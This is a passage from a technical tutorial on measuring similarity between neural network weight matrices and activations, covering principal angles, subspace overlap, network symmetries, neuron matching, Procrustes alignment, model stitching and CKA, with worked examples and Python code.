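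The principal angles can be summarized in many other ways. Ye and Lim list eight distances, and *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) uses the mean angle to measure how far one change to a training method turns the gradients of each layer. Ye and Lim also state a theorem that any distance between k-dimensional subspaces that doesn't change when both rotate together must be a function of the principal angles, so a new distance of this kind can't add information beyond those angles. Each summary also discards some of the information in the angles. For example, the overlap is 0.5 both for two planes that share one direction and are perpendicular in the other, and for subspaces whose principal angles are all 45°. *Grassmann angles between real or complex subspaces* (2019) criticizes the common practice of presenting an angle between subspaces without explaining its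 shortcomings. A plot of the sorted cosines takes little room and preserves all the angles.

### Overlap as a matrix cosine

Subspace overlap is the most convenient default of the four. It lies between 0 and 1 for every k, and it equals the average share of squared length that a random unit vector from one subspace keeps when projected onto the other. It can be computed without finding the singular values of M, because their squares add up to the sum of the squared entries of M. For the two planes, the overlap is (0.36 + 0.64 + 0.16 + 0.09)/2 = 0.625.

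It is also a matrix cosine. Let P_A = Q_AQ_Aᵀ be the matrix that projects any vector onto the first subspace, and P_B the same for the second. Then:

```
tr(P_A P_B) = tr(Q_AQ_Aᵀ Q_BQ_Bᵀ) = ‖Q_AᵀQ_B‖² = cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ
‖P_A‖² = ‖P_B‖² = k
cos(P_A, P_B) = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k
```

The overlap thus inherits the properties of the matrix cosine, including the difficulty of deciding what counts as high. For two planes in three dimensions, an overlap of 0.625 is about what chance would produce. The planes share a line, so their overlap is at least 0.5, and for planes chosen at random it averages 2/3. The shared line makes the first cosine 1, and the second equals, up to sign, the cosine between the planes' perpendiculars. The squared cosine between two random directions in three dimensions averages 1/3, so the overlap averages (1 + 1/3)/2. An overlap of 0.625 means the planes meet at 60°,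 and exactly half of all random pairs meet at a larger angle. In d dimensions, the average overlap for random k-dimensional subspaces is k/d, and any reported overlap needs this average for comparison.

### Weighting directions by strength

The overlap counts each of the k directions equally, however strongly the map responds to it. The read Gram matrix WᵀW keeps the strengths. With σᵢ and vᵢ as the strengths and input directions of A, and τⱼ and qⱼ as those of B, the matrix cosine of the two read Gram matrices is:

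```
cos(AᵀA, BᵀB) = Σᵢ Σⱼ σᵢ² τⱼ² (vᵢ·qⱼ)² / √( Σᵢ σᵢ⁴ · Σⱼ τⱼ⁴ )
```

If each map has k nonzero singular values, all equal within that map, the singular values cancel and the formula gives the subspace overlap. Otherwise, it is the same comparison with each direction weighted by its squared singular value. No term is negative, so the terms can't cancel one another, and the score is 0 only if the read subspaces are perpendicular. Replacing the input directions with the output directions gives the score for WWᵀ, the write Gram matrix.

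If the inputs have the identity as their second-moment matrix, WWᵀ is the second-moment matrix of the outputs, so the write score compares the directions along which the two maps' outputs vary. In the data-weighted version that Bushnaq and colleagues use, WWᵀ becomes, up to a constant, the covariance matrix of the map's outputs on real text.

Gram matrices square the strengths, so strong directions dominate the comparison. In the earlier example of two matrices that share one piece of strength 10 but none of their 25 pieces of strength 1, the matrix cosine was 0.8. If the input directions of the weak pieces are all perpendicular, the cosine of the read Gram matrices is 0.998, while the overlap of the full read subspaces is only 1/26, or 0.04. The Gram cosine is high because nearly all the large responses come from one shared direction, even though the two maps have access to almost entirely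 different information. If we take the square root of each Gram matrix before comparing them, the directions are weighted by their unsquared strengths, and the cosine here is 0.8.

The Gram matrices can be large, but the score doesn't require them, because tr(AᵀABᵀB) = ‖ABᵀ‖². In Python:

```python
import numpy as np

def top_directions(W, k, side):
    U, s, Vt = np.linalg.svd(W, full_matrices=False)
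    return Vt[:k].T if side == "read" else U[:, :k]

def subspace_overlap(QA, QB):      # equal numbers of columns
    cosines = np.linalg.svd(QA.T @ QB, compute_uv=False)
    return (cosines ** 2).mean()

def read_gram_cosine(A, B):        # for the write score, pass A.T and B.T
    norm = np.linalg.norm
    return norm(A @ B.T) ** 2 / (norm(A @ A.T) * norm(B @ B.T))
```

### Choosing the number of directions

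Measuring subspace overlap requires a value for k, and most weight matrices don't determine one. A trained 768 × 768 matrix usually has 768 nonzero singular values, so its read subspace is the whole space and overlaps perfectly with that of any other full-rank matrix of that size.

Some maps have a small rank by design. LoRA, a fine-tuning method, stores the update to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, so the user sets the rank in advance. *EfficientXpert* (Zhao, Pitts and Qin, 2025) compares such updates by the Grassmann distance between their top eight output directions. Eight is a natural choice because the updates have rank 8, but the configured rank can overstate how many directions an update uses.

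Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, measure this with the effective rank. They divide the singular values by their sum, compute the entropy of the resulting proportions, and take its exponential. A matrix with r equal singular values has an effective rank of r, and a matrix with one dominant value has an effective rank close to 1. In one of their experiments, adapters with a configured rank of 896 had an effective rank of 361.

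An effective rank is a useful check on the choice of k, but it doesn't determine k. Sawada and Goyal also use a second version, based on squared singular values, which equals ‖W‖⁴/‖WᵀW‖². For the matrix with one singular value of 10 and 25 singular values of 1, the first version gives 18.1 and the second gives 1.6.

Another approach, used by Björck and Golub, is to set a tolerance and keep the fewest directions for which the squared singular values left out add up to no more than that tolerance. Leaving out the weakest directions also makes the angles more reliable, because small errors in the weights can turn a subspace a long way when it includes very weak directions. In their error analysis, Björck and Golub find that the angles between two column spaces are well determined when each matrix's largest singular value isn't many times its smallest.

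For the same 26-piece matrix, keeping 90% of the total squared strength means keeping the strong piece and 13 of the 25 weak ones. Nothing distinguishes those 13 from the other 12, so the choice is arbitrary.

### Why the top k can be unstable

The same trouble arises whenever the kth and (k+1)th singular values are close. Let A = diag(5, 1.01, 1) and B = diag(5, 1, 1.01), which have a cosine above 0.99999. Their read subspaces have an overlap of 1 for k = 1 and k = 3, but only 0.5 for k = 2, because A's subspace then contains the first and second axes while B's contains the first and third.

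The classical result on this subject is a theorem that Davis and Kahan published in 1970. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, extend it to singular vectors of matrices of any shape. *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) states their bound for the top k directions. With E = B − A, and ‖E‖₂ for the largest singular value of E, it is:

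```
√(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θₖ)  ≤  2√k (2σ₁ + ‖E‖₂) ‖E‖₂ / (σₖ² − σₖ₊₁²)
```

The left side equals √(k(1 − overlap)), so a small right side guarantees a high overlap. In the example, ‖E‖₂ is 0.01. For k = 1, the gap in the denominator is about 24 and the bound is 0.008. For k = 2, the gap is 0.02 and the bound is 14, which guarantees nothing because the left side cannot exceed √2.

The bound depends only on the size of the gap, whether the directions below the cut are noise or meaningful. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) uses this fact to explain changes during neural-network training. It tracks the dominant subspace over a sliding window of training steps and reports that the subspace rotates as the gap at its edge closes, because another direction replaces the one at the edge. The theorem shows only that such a rotation becomes possible, since the upper bound on the angles can grow without the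 angles themselves growing. The bound is also of little use unless the gap is large compared with E. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (Tran and Vu, 2025) addresses moderate gaps.

A low overlap at a single k is therefore weak evidence that two maps differ. If both matrices have a wide gap in their singular values at the same position, k should be set there. Otherwise, one can compute the overlap for every k and plot it next to k/d. A dip that recovers a few steps later, as in the example, suggests that directions with nearly equal singular values have swapped order. The cosine of the Gram matrices has no cutoff, so a small change in the weights changes it only slightly. In the example it is above 0.99999.

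### Subspaces of different sizes

A threshold or a gap will often select different numbers of directions from the two matrices, and Ye and Lim see no reason to expect the numbers to match. The algorithm still works if the subspaces have dimensions k and l, with k the smaller. M is then a k × l matrix whose k singular values are the cosines of the principal angles, as *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) derives. How to treat the l − k unpaired directions remains an open question.

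For subspaces of different dimensions, Ye and Lim use only as many principal angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. They measure the distance from the smaller subspace to the nearest subspace of the same dimension inside the larger. They prove that the distance is the same if the smaller subspace is instead extended to the larger one's dimension, in whichever way brings it closest to the larger. The distance is 0 whenever the larger subspace contains the smaller, even though the two differ, so it isn't a true metric. Ye and Lim construct a separate metric for applications that need one.

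Measures that sum the squared cosines differ in what they divide the sum by. Dividing by k, the dimension of the smaller subspace, gives the share of the smaller subspace that lies in the larger. Dividing by l, the dimension of the larger, gives the share of the larger that lies in the smaller, with each unmatched direction treated as orthogonal to the smaller subspace. Dividing by √(kl) gives the matrix cosine of the two projection matrices. For a line that lies in a plane, the three results are 1, 0.5 and 0.71.

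The first suits questions about containment, such as whether an update stays within the strongest directions of the original weights. High scores also become easier to reach as l grows, because a random k-dimensional subspace has on average a fraction l/d of its squared length inside the larger subspace.

### How the directions pair up

Two maps can have perfect overlap in both their read and write subspaces and still differ greatly. If the columns of U span a k-dimensional write subspace and those of V span a k-dimensional read subspace, then UCVᵀ has exactly these subspaces for every invertible k × k matrix C. The matrix C determines which input direction produces which output direction, how strongly, and with what sign, and subspace overlap measures none of this.

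A map's read and write Gram matrices partly determine which input direction it sends to which output direction. If two maps have identical read and write Gram matrices, and each map's nonzero singular values are all different, then both maps pair the directions in the same way, because each input direction must go with the output direction that has the same singular value. The maps can then differ only in the sign of each singular component. For example, W and −W always have identical Gram matrices, though their cosine is −1.

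This recovery is fragile when the strengths are close. Suppose one map has the pieces 1.01u₁v₁ᵀ and u₂v₂ᵀ and another has 1.01u₂v₁ᵀ and u₁v₂ᵀ. The pairings are swapped, so the matrix cosine is 0, but the read score is 1 and the write score is 0.9998. Read and write scores near 1 are compatible with any matrix cosine from −1 to 1.

The matrix U_AᵀBV_A expresses B in the singular directions of A and shows how B pairs them. Entry (i, j) measures how much of A's ith output direction B produces when given A's jth input direction. If the matrix is diagonal with positive entries, B pairs the directions as A does. Negative diagonal entries mean that B reverses the sign of the corresponding outputs, and large off-diagonal entries mean that it pairs the same directions differently.

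## Bringing two models into common coordinates

Two networks trained from different random starts don't share coordinates, so a low score between their maps may reflect nothing more than a different numbering of the neurons. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, give an example with two hidden neurons, in which each network computes W₂ ReLU(W₁x):

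```
First network:     W₁ = | 1  0 |     W₂ = | 3  0 |
                        | 0  2 |          | 0  1 |

Neurons swapped:   W₁ = | 0  2 |     W₂ = | 0  3 |
                        | 1  0 |          | 1  0 |
```

Both networks turn (x₁, x₂) into (3 ReLU(x₁), 2 ReLU(x₂)). But the cosine between the first network's W₁ and the swapped version is 0, because the nonzero entries of the two matrices are in different places. The same is true of W₂.

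A symmetry of a network is a change to its weights that does not change the function it computes. Anyone comparing weights across separately trained models has to cancel or undo these symmetries first.

### Four symmetries

Reordering the neurons replaces W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ, where P is a permutation matrix. In a wide layer, a random reordering rarely makes the cosine exactly 0, because it doesn't change the component that all the neurons share, their mean vector of incoming weights w̄. Over all orderings, the cosine between W₁ and PW₁ averages m‖w̄‖²/‖W₁‖², where m is the number of neurons. In the example this is 0.5, the average of 1 and 0.

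Rescaling a neuron can also change the weights without changing the function. For positive c, ReLU(cx) = c ReLU(x), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the function the same. If the first neuron's incoming weight grows from 1 to 10 and its outgoing weight shrinks from 3 to 0.3, the cosine between the old and new matrices is 0.61 for W₁ and 0.58 for W₂. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) removes this freedom by scaling each neuron's incoming weights to length 1 and compensating in the next layer.

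GELU, a smooth function that many transformers use instead of ReLU, doesn't allow such rescaling, but gated layers do. A gated layer applies a nonlinear function to the output of one linear map, then multiplies the result entry by entry with the output of a second linear map. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, point out that any nonzero factor can move from the second map into the layer's output matrix. For example, a factor of −1 flips every sign in both matrices, which leaves the layer's function unchanged but gives each matrix a cosine of −1 with its original.

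The freedom to replace W_V with GW_V inside an attention head means the cosine between the old and new W_V can take almost any value, including −1. The heads of a layer can also change order. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that a head can also split. One head with OV matrix M computes the same function as two heads that share its QK matrix and have OV matrices αM and (1 − α)M, so a one-to-one matching of heads can miss a real correspondence.

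Rotating the residual stream leaves a model's output unchanged if the weights are adjusted to match. If every vector x in the stream becomes Rx, a matrix W that reads from the stream becomes WRᵀ, a matrix W that writes to it becomes RW, and an OV matrix M becomes RMRᵀ. Li and Shen derive this for models with RMSNorm, a normalisation step that divides each vector by the root-mean-square of its entries. The symmetry is exact once the step's learned scales are multiplied into the next weight matrix. LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean entry, reduces to the same form.

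For a random rotation R, the cosine between W and WRᵀ averages 0. For a d × d OV matrix M, the cosine between M and RMRᵀ averages (tr M)²/(d‖M‖²), because the rotation leaves any multiple of the identity inside M unchanged. Two heads that simply copy their input would therefore score 1 even if their models' coordinates had not been aligned.

| Symmetry | New weights | What stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
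| Reordered neurons | PW₁ and W₂Pᵀ | W₁ᵀW₁, W₂W₂ᵀ and W₂W₁ |
| Rescaled neurons, with D diagonal | DW₁ and W₂D⁻¹ | W₂W₁ |
| Change inside a head | GW_V and W_OG⁻¹ | W_OW_V |
| Rotated residual stream | WRᵀ for reading, RW for writing | WWᵀ for reading, WᵀW for writing |

### Products in which a symmetry cancels

The simplest remedy is to compare a product that the symmetry doesn't change, such as a head's OV or QK matrix, instead of its factors. The two factors of a LoRA adapter have the same ambiguity, and comparing their product avoids it too. Rotary position encoding complicates the QK comparison because it rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. The attention score then depends on W_QᵀT_kW_K, with a different rotation T_k for each distance k between tokens, so the plain QK matrix describes only distance 0.

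The product W₂W₁ does not change when a feed-forward layer's hidden units are reordered or rescaled, but it ignores the nonlinearity, so layers that compute different functions can share the same product. For example, W₂W₁ is 2 for both ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and 2 ReLU(x), but the first equals x everywhere and the second is 0 for every negative x. In layers that multiply instead of applying a ReLU, a symmetrised product does determine the function, and tensor similarity relies on this.

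OV and QK matrices still use the coordinates of the residual stream, so separately trained models need a further step.

### Comparing maps in token space

Two language models with the same tokenizer share the tokens as a common set of axes. Let E be a model's embedding matrix, with one column per token, and let U be its unembedding matrix, with one row per token. U turns the final vector of the residual stream into a logit (score) for each possible next token. Elhage and colleagues combine these with an attention head's OV matrix M to get UME, whose entry (i, j) is the amount that attending to token j adds to the logit of token i. Rotating the residual stream by R leaves UME unchanged, because (URᵀ)(RMRᵀ)(RE) = UME.

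With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this matrix has 2.5 billion entries, but the cosine doesn't require building it:

```
T₁ = U₁M₁E₁     T₂ = U₂M₂E₂
tr(T₁ᵀT₂) = tr( E₁ᵀM₁ᵀ U₁ᵀU₂ M₂E₂ ) = tr( M₁ᵀ (U₁ᵀU₂) M₂ (E₂E₁ᵀ) )
```

The last step moves E₁ᵀ from the front of the product to the back, which doesn't change a trace. The two brackets hold cross-Gram matrices, the inner products between the coordinates of one model and those of the other, taken over the vocabulary. For two models of width 768, each has about 590,000 entries. The widths don't have to match. In Python:

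```python
def token_inner(Ma, Ea, Ua, Mb, Eb, Ub):
    # E: width x vocabulary, U: vocabulary x width
    return (Ma * ((Ua.T @ Ub) @ Mb @ (Eb @ Ea.T))).sum()

def token_space_cosine(a, b):          # each is a tuple (M, E, U)
    return token_inner(*a, *b) / (token_inner(*a, *a) * token_inner(*b, *b)) ** 0.5
```

Before computing the score, it is best to subtract the mean row of U from each row, because adding the same number to every logit changes no prediction. The learned scales of the normalisation layers should be multiplied into M and U. Every token counts equally by default, so thousands of rare tokens have more influence than the few that make up most text. Multiplying each column of E by the square root of its token's frequency corrects this. If the vocabularies differ, one can keep only the tokens they share. QK matrices can be compared the same way, with E on both sides.

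The method treats a head as if it read only the embeddings and wrote directly to the output. This is reasonable for what first-layer heads read and what last-layer heads write. Middle-layer heads also read information that earlier layers have added and the embeddings lack, so two heads that do the same thing with that information can still get a low similarity score.

### Matching neurons

Hidden neurons have no token axes, so we must find the reordering of one model's neurons that best matches the other's. For one hidden layer, we score every pair of neurons, one from each model, by adding the inner product of their incoming weights to the inner product of their outgoing weights. We then pick the one-to-one pairing with the largest total score. This is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve in time proportional to the cube of the number of neurons.

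```python
from scipy.optimize import linear_sum_assignment

def match_neurons(W1a, W2a, W1b, W2b):     # assumes shared inputs and outputs
    pair_scores = W1a @ W1b.T + W2a.T @ W2b
    _, order = linear_sum_assignment(pair_scores, maximize=True)
    return W1b[order], W2b[:, order]
```

In the two-neuron example, the correct pairs score 10 and 5 and the incorrect pairs score 0, so the function undoes the swap and the cosine returns to 1.

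In a deeper network the layers depend on each other, since the incoming weights of one layer are in the order of the layer before. Finding the best orders for all layers at once is NP-hard. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2023), in *Git Re-Basin*, made an approximate method popular:

1. Start with the neurons of both networks in their original order.
2. Visit the hidden layers in random order. At each one, hold the neighbouring layers fixed and solve the assignment problem for that layer.
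3. Repeat until no layer changes.

The procedure always stops, but it may not find the best answer. It doesn't use data, which makes it fast, and *Git Re-Basin* reports that it was surprisingly competitive with methods that do. *Model Merging* (2026) describes one data-based method, which pairs neurons whose activations are similar across a dataset. Kutomanov pairs ReLU neurons by the overlap between the sets of inputs that activate them, a measure that doesn't depend on scale.

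Ainsworth and colleagues wanted to average networks rather than compare them, so this literature measures success by the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the straight line between two sets of weights, minus the loss at the ends. Theus and colleagues extended weight matching to transformers by also fitting one rotation of the residual stream, then trained the alignment further to lower the loss of the blended model. Li and Shen tested both methods on larger models. The first two columns of barriers below come from Theus and colleagues, and the other three come from Li and Shen. ViT stands for vision transformer.

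| Alignment | Small ViT | Small GPT-2 | ViT-Base | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 | 6.57 | 6.28 | 4.99 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 1.57 | 6.50 | 6.04 | 5.65 |
| Alignment trained on the loss | 0.00 | 0.41 | 2.00 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

Weight matching removes most of the barrier in the small models and almost none in the large ones, and it raises the barrier for Pythia-410M. Li and Shen reduced the barrier for Pythia-160M to 0.18 by transforming both models instead of one. Weight matching seems to be worse at finding the rotation than the pairing. In both papers, further training after weight matching left the pairing of neurons and heads almost unchanged, while Theus and colleagues found that it adjusted the rotation, mostly by angles under 45°.

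A low cosine after weight matching is therefore poor evidence that two large transformers differ. A low barrier doesn't prove that their weights agree, since it measures only loss. Two good networks also need not match, as Ainsworth and colleagues give a counterexample to the theory that reordering brings all solutions into one low-loss region. Matching raises the score of unrelated layers too, because it picks the best pairing out of a huge number, so any baseline has to go through the same matching.

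### Scoring neurons by their best partners

DOCS, short for distribution of cosine similarity, skips the one-to-one pairing. Min and Wang (2025), in *DOCS*, compute it from two matrices whose columns are the weight vectors of individual neurons:

1. Take the cosine between every column of the first matrix and every column of the second.
2. For each column, keep the largest absolute cosine. Do this in both directions.
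3. Fit a Gumbel distribution, which describes the maxima of many random numbers, to each of the two lists.
4. Average the two location parameters, which mark where the distributions peak.

The result lies between 0 and 1 and stays the same if the neurons are reordered. Because it depends on the coordinates of the vectors, it suits layers that read from or write to the same residual stream, but not two separately trained models. Taking absolute values also makes a neuron match its exact opposite. This is harmless where signs can flip freely, as in part of a gated layer, but not for ReLU neurons, because a ReLU neuron and its opposite respond to different inputs.

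Min and Wang applied DOCS mainly to pairs of layers within one model. The similarity between layers' weights fell with distance, except that the first and last layers were somewhat alike. In one of the feed-forward matrices of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, layers 7 to 12 formed a cluster with scores about twice those elsewhere. In Mixtral, where each layer has eight alternative feed-forward networks called experts, typically one expert per layer was less similar to the other seven than they were to each other.

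Every matrix that Min and Wang compared between a base model and its instruction-tuned version scored above 0.7. Because the two models share coordinates, comparing each neuron with its own counterpart would be a stricter test. Min and Wang also argue for DOCS because its scores for pairs of layers were the most unevenly distributed of the eight measures they tried, with a Gini coefficient of 0.075 against 0.049 for linear CKA. The higher coefficient shows that DOCS produces more contrast, but not that the contrast is in the right places.

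### Fitting a rotation to activations

For maps in the middle of two separately trained models, the activations can supply the common coordinates. Run both models on the same inputs and record the residual stream as X_A and X_B, with one centred row per input. Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection R that brings Rx_B closest to x_A on average. Expanding the squared distance gives:

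```
Σ ‖x_A − Rx_B‖² = ‖X_A‖² + ‖X_B‖² − 2 tr(R X_BᵀX_A)
```

Only the last term depends on R. If X_AᵀX_B has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, the term is largest for R = UVᵀ, and the trace then equals the sum of the singular values in S. The whole comparison runs as follows:

1. Split the inputs into two halves by document, so that no text contributes to both.
2. Fit R on the first half.
3. Carry model B's map into model A's coordinates. An OV matrix M_B becomes RM_BRᵀ, a reading matrix W becomes WRᵀ, and a writing matrix becomes RW.
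4. Compute the data-weighted matrix cosine with model A's map, using activations from the second half.

Weighting by the data matters more here than when comparing fine-tunes. Directions in which the activations hardly vary barely affect the fit, so the rotation is nearly arbitrary in those directions. An unweighted cosine would count the resulting mismatch as a difference between the maps.

The held-out half guards against overfitting, which is a risk because a rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters. With far fewer inputs than dimensions, a rotation can align even unrelated random activations almost perfectly, because random points in a high-dimensional space are all about equally far apart. *Generalized Shape Metrics* finds that more flexible alignments require more inputs before the estimate stabilizes. One test on convolutional networks treated every pixel position as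 a separate coordinate, and the estimated distance between two layers was still rising at 10,000 images.

Theus and colleagues fit the rotation to weights instead, by stacking the matrices that touch the residual stream. This method needs no data, but it is circular if the stack includes the maps being compared. Fitting the rotation to the token embeddings alone is safer. CKA needs no rotation, but it compares activations rather than the maps.

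### The free-rotation trap

It is natural to think that the fairest score is the best one available, and so to choose the rotations that maximise the cosine itself. If both sides of the map may rotate independently, this destroys the comparison. Take the following two maps:

```
A = | 3  0 |     B = | 0  1 |
    | 0  1 |         | 3  0 |
```

The cosine similarity of A and B is 0. Swapping B's two outputs turns it into A, and the cosine becomes 1. Any two matrices with the same shape and the same singular values can also be made equal by rotating or reflecting the input and output coordinates of one of them.

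To prove it, let P and Q be any orthogonal matrices, and write A as the sum of pieces σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ and PBQ as the sum of pieces τⱼpⱼqⱼᵀ. Rotation doesn't change singular values, so the τⱼ are those of B. Using the fact that a product xy is at most (x² + y²)/2:

```
tr(AᵀPBQ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ σᵢτⱼ (uᵢ·pⱼ)(vᵢ·qⱼ)
          ≤ Σᵢ Σⱼ σᵢτⱼ cᵢⱼ,   where cᵢⱼ = ½(uᵢ·pⱼ)² + ½(vᵢ·qⱼ)²
```

Suppose the matrices are square (if not, add rows or columns of zeros). Each row and each column of c then sums to 1, because the squared components of a unit vector do. By Birkhoff's theorem, such a matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, so the sum can't exceed its value for the best one-to-one pairing of the σᵢ with the τⱼ. The best pairing puts the largest with the largest, the second with the second, and so on. This is the von Neumann bound mentioned earlier, usually called his trace inequality. The rotations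 that turn B's singular directions onto A's, in order, reach the bound, so:

```
best score = (σ₁τ₁ + σ₂τ₂ + …) / √( (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)(τ₁² + τ₂² + …) )
```

The formula no longer depends on the maps' input and output directions, or on how each map pairs them. Two large matrices of independent random numbers have nearly the same singular values, so they score close to 1.

Restricting the rotations reduces the problem but does not remove it. If only the output side may rotate, the best score depends only on the read Gram matrices, so any two orthogonal matrices score 1. Min and Wang similarly criticize CKA and related measures for giving every pair of orthogonal weight matrices the same score. Using one rotation for both sides, as the residual stream requires, is even safer, but two symmetric matrices with the same eigenvalues still score 1.

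The rotation must therefore come from something other than the maps it will be used to compare. This also rules out fitting the output rotation to the outputs of the two maps, because that fit maximises the same inner product that the data-weighted cosine then measures. It is better to fit the rotation to activations of the whole residual stream, because a single head contributes only a small part of them.

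### Stitching as a check on the alignment

An alignment can also be tested by its effect on model behaviour. Model stitching runs the first layers of one model, converts their activations with a fitted map, and passes the result to the later layers of another model. If the map preserves the information those later layers use, the combined model should perform about as well as the second model does alone.

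In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this for pairs of language models of different sizes. They fitted an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) in each direction, minimizing only the distance between activations and a penalty for the two maps failing to invert each other. The table gives the next-token prediction loss.

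| Pair | Small model | Large model | Small into large | Large into small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Stitching GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium barely raises the loss compared with the small model alone. Chen and colleagues describe performance in general as close to that of the original models, but this overstates the result for Gemma, whose loss rises from 2.36 to 3.28. At that loss, the correct next token gets, on a geometric average, only 40% of the probability it got before stitching. The fitted maps also transferred individual directions between models. Classifiers trained on the smaller Pythia model's activations worked on the larger one's without retraining. Vectors that made Gemma answer in a given language transferred well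 for some languages and badly for others.

Many researchers instead train the stitch on the final task, which makes success much weaker evidence of similarity. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network to recognise plain patches of colour and another to recognise greyscale handwritten digits. They stitched the first into the second, using only colour patches as inputs and labelling each colour as a digit. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every layer. Replacing the first network's activations with ten clusters of random noise also worked. A linear map can send ten well-separated clusters to wherever the second network represents its ten digits, whatever the clusters stand for.

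The result can also depend on which model is stitched into which. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) shows that a stitch can use directions in the first model that have no effect on that model's own behaviour. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that two representations should be called similar only if each can be stitched well into the other. For example, a layer's input can always be stitched into its output by using the layer itself as the stitch, but if the layer discards information, no stitch in the other direction can recover it.

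Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test. They optimise random noise until the first network represents it almost exactly as it represents a real image. They then train the stitch on these synthetic images, with the second network's own response to them as the target. If the first network represents a synthetic image as a cat but the second represents it as noise, the stitch has nothing useful to learn. One of their networks had learned to classify images by the colour of an added pixel. Under standard stitching, its deep layers appeared highly similar to those of an ordinary network, even when the stitch was fitted to activations alone. Under the stricter test, the similarity fell to chance. All their experiments used image classifiers, so it is unclear how well the test would work for language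 models.

The simplest way to check a Procrustes fit is to insert the fitted rotation without further training and measure the loss on held-out inputs in both directions. Restricting the form of the stitch can also show which symmetry relates two models. Godfrey and colleagues allowed the stitch only to reorder the coordinates and rescale them by positive factors. Accuracy fell sharply when they stitched vision transformers this way after a whole block. They had expected this because the blocks don't end in an activation function, which would tie the features to individual axes.

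## Comparing activations on the same inputs

Comparing two separately trained models by their activations avoids the fitted rotation that comparing their maps requires, so the score doesn't depend on that fit. A researcher runs both models on the same n inputs and, within each model, computes the similarity between the activations for every pair of inputs. This gives each model an n × n matrix whose rows and columns correspond to inputs instead of neurons. The two matrices can therefore be compared entry by entry, even if the models order their neurons differently or have different widths.

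### From activations to CKA

Let X hold one model's activations, with one row per input, and let Y hold the other's. Linear CKA takes three steps:

1. Subtract from every column of X and Y its mean.
2. Compute the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ.
3. Take the matrix cosine of K and L.

Suppose two models with two neurons each receive four photographs. Their centred activations are:

```
               Model A       Model B
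cat, day        2   1         1   2
dog, night      2  −1        −1   2
car, night     −2   1        −1  −2
truck, day     −2  −1         1  −2
```

One neuron in each model separates animals from vehicles. Model A's other neuron separates the smaller of each kind from the larger, while model B's separates day from night. The matrix cosine of the two tables themselves is 0. The Gram matrices are:

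```
K = |  5   3  −3  −5 |     L = |  5   3  −5  −3 |
    |  3   5  −5  −3 |         |  3   5  −3  −5 |
    | −3  −5   5   3 |         | −5  −3   5   3 |
    | −5  −3   3   5 |         | −3  −5   3   5 |
```

Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 64 for each row, so the inner product over the four rows is 256. Each squared norm is 4 × (25 + 9 + 9 + 25) = 272, so CKA is 256/272, or about 0.94.

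That is a high score for two models that share only one of their two features. The shared feature's activations are twice as large as the other's, so its variance is four times as large. The squared norm of a Gram matrix depends on the square of the variance, so the shared feature counts 16 times as much as the other.

As with weights, nobody needs to build the Gram matrices to get the score. For centred X and Y:

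```
CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )
```

In Python:

```python
import numpy as np

def linear_cka(X, Y):          # one row per input, in the same order
    X = X - X.mean(axis=0)
    Y = Y - Y.mean(axis=0)
    norm = np.linalg.norm
    return norm(X.T @ Y) ** 2 / (norm(X.T @ X) * norm(Y.T @ Y))
```

Centring matters a great deal. If each model had a third neuron whose value was always 10, every entry of K and L would grow by 100, and the uncentred cosine would be 0.9999. Even if the centred Gram matrices had a cosine of 0, the uncentred cosine would still be 0.998.

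*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks, but the formula is older. Statisticians have known the linear version since 1976 as the RV coefficient. Machine-learning researchers began using the cosine between two similarity matrices in 2002, under the name kernel alignment, and added the centring later. A kernel is any function that scores the similarity of two inputs, and CKA works with kernels other than the inner product. The usual alternative is the RBF kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which emphasises close neighbours when σ is small. Kornblith et al. got similar results with both kernels in most experiments, and nearly everyone since has used the inner product. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of forgetting during fine-tuning, defines a local variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are among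 each other's nearest neighbours in both models.

### Canonical correlations as principal angles

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of one model's neurons and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with those already found. A weighted sum Xa is a vector in the column space of X, with one entry for each of the n inputs. The correlation between two centred vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so CCA finds the principal angles described earlier, and the canonical correlations are their cosines.

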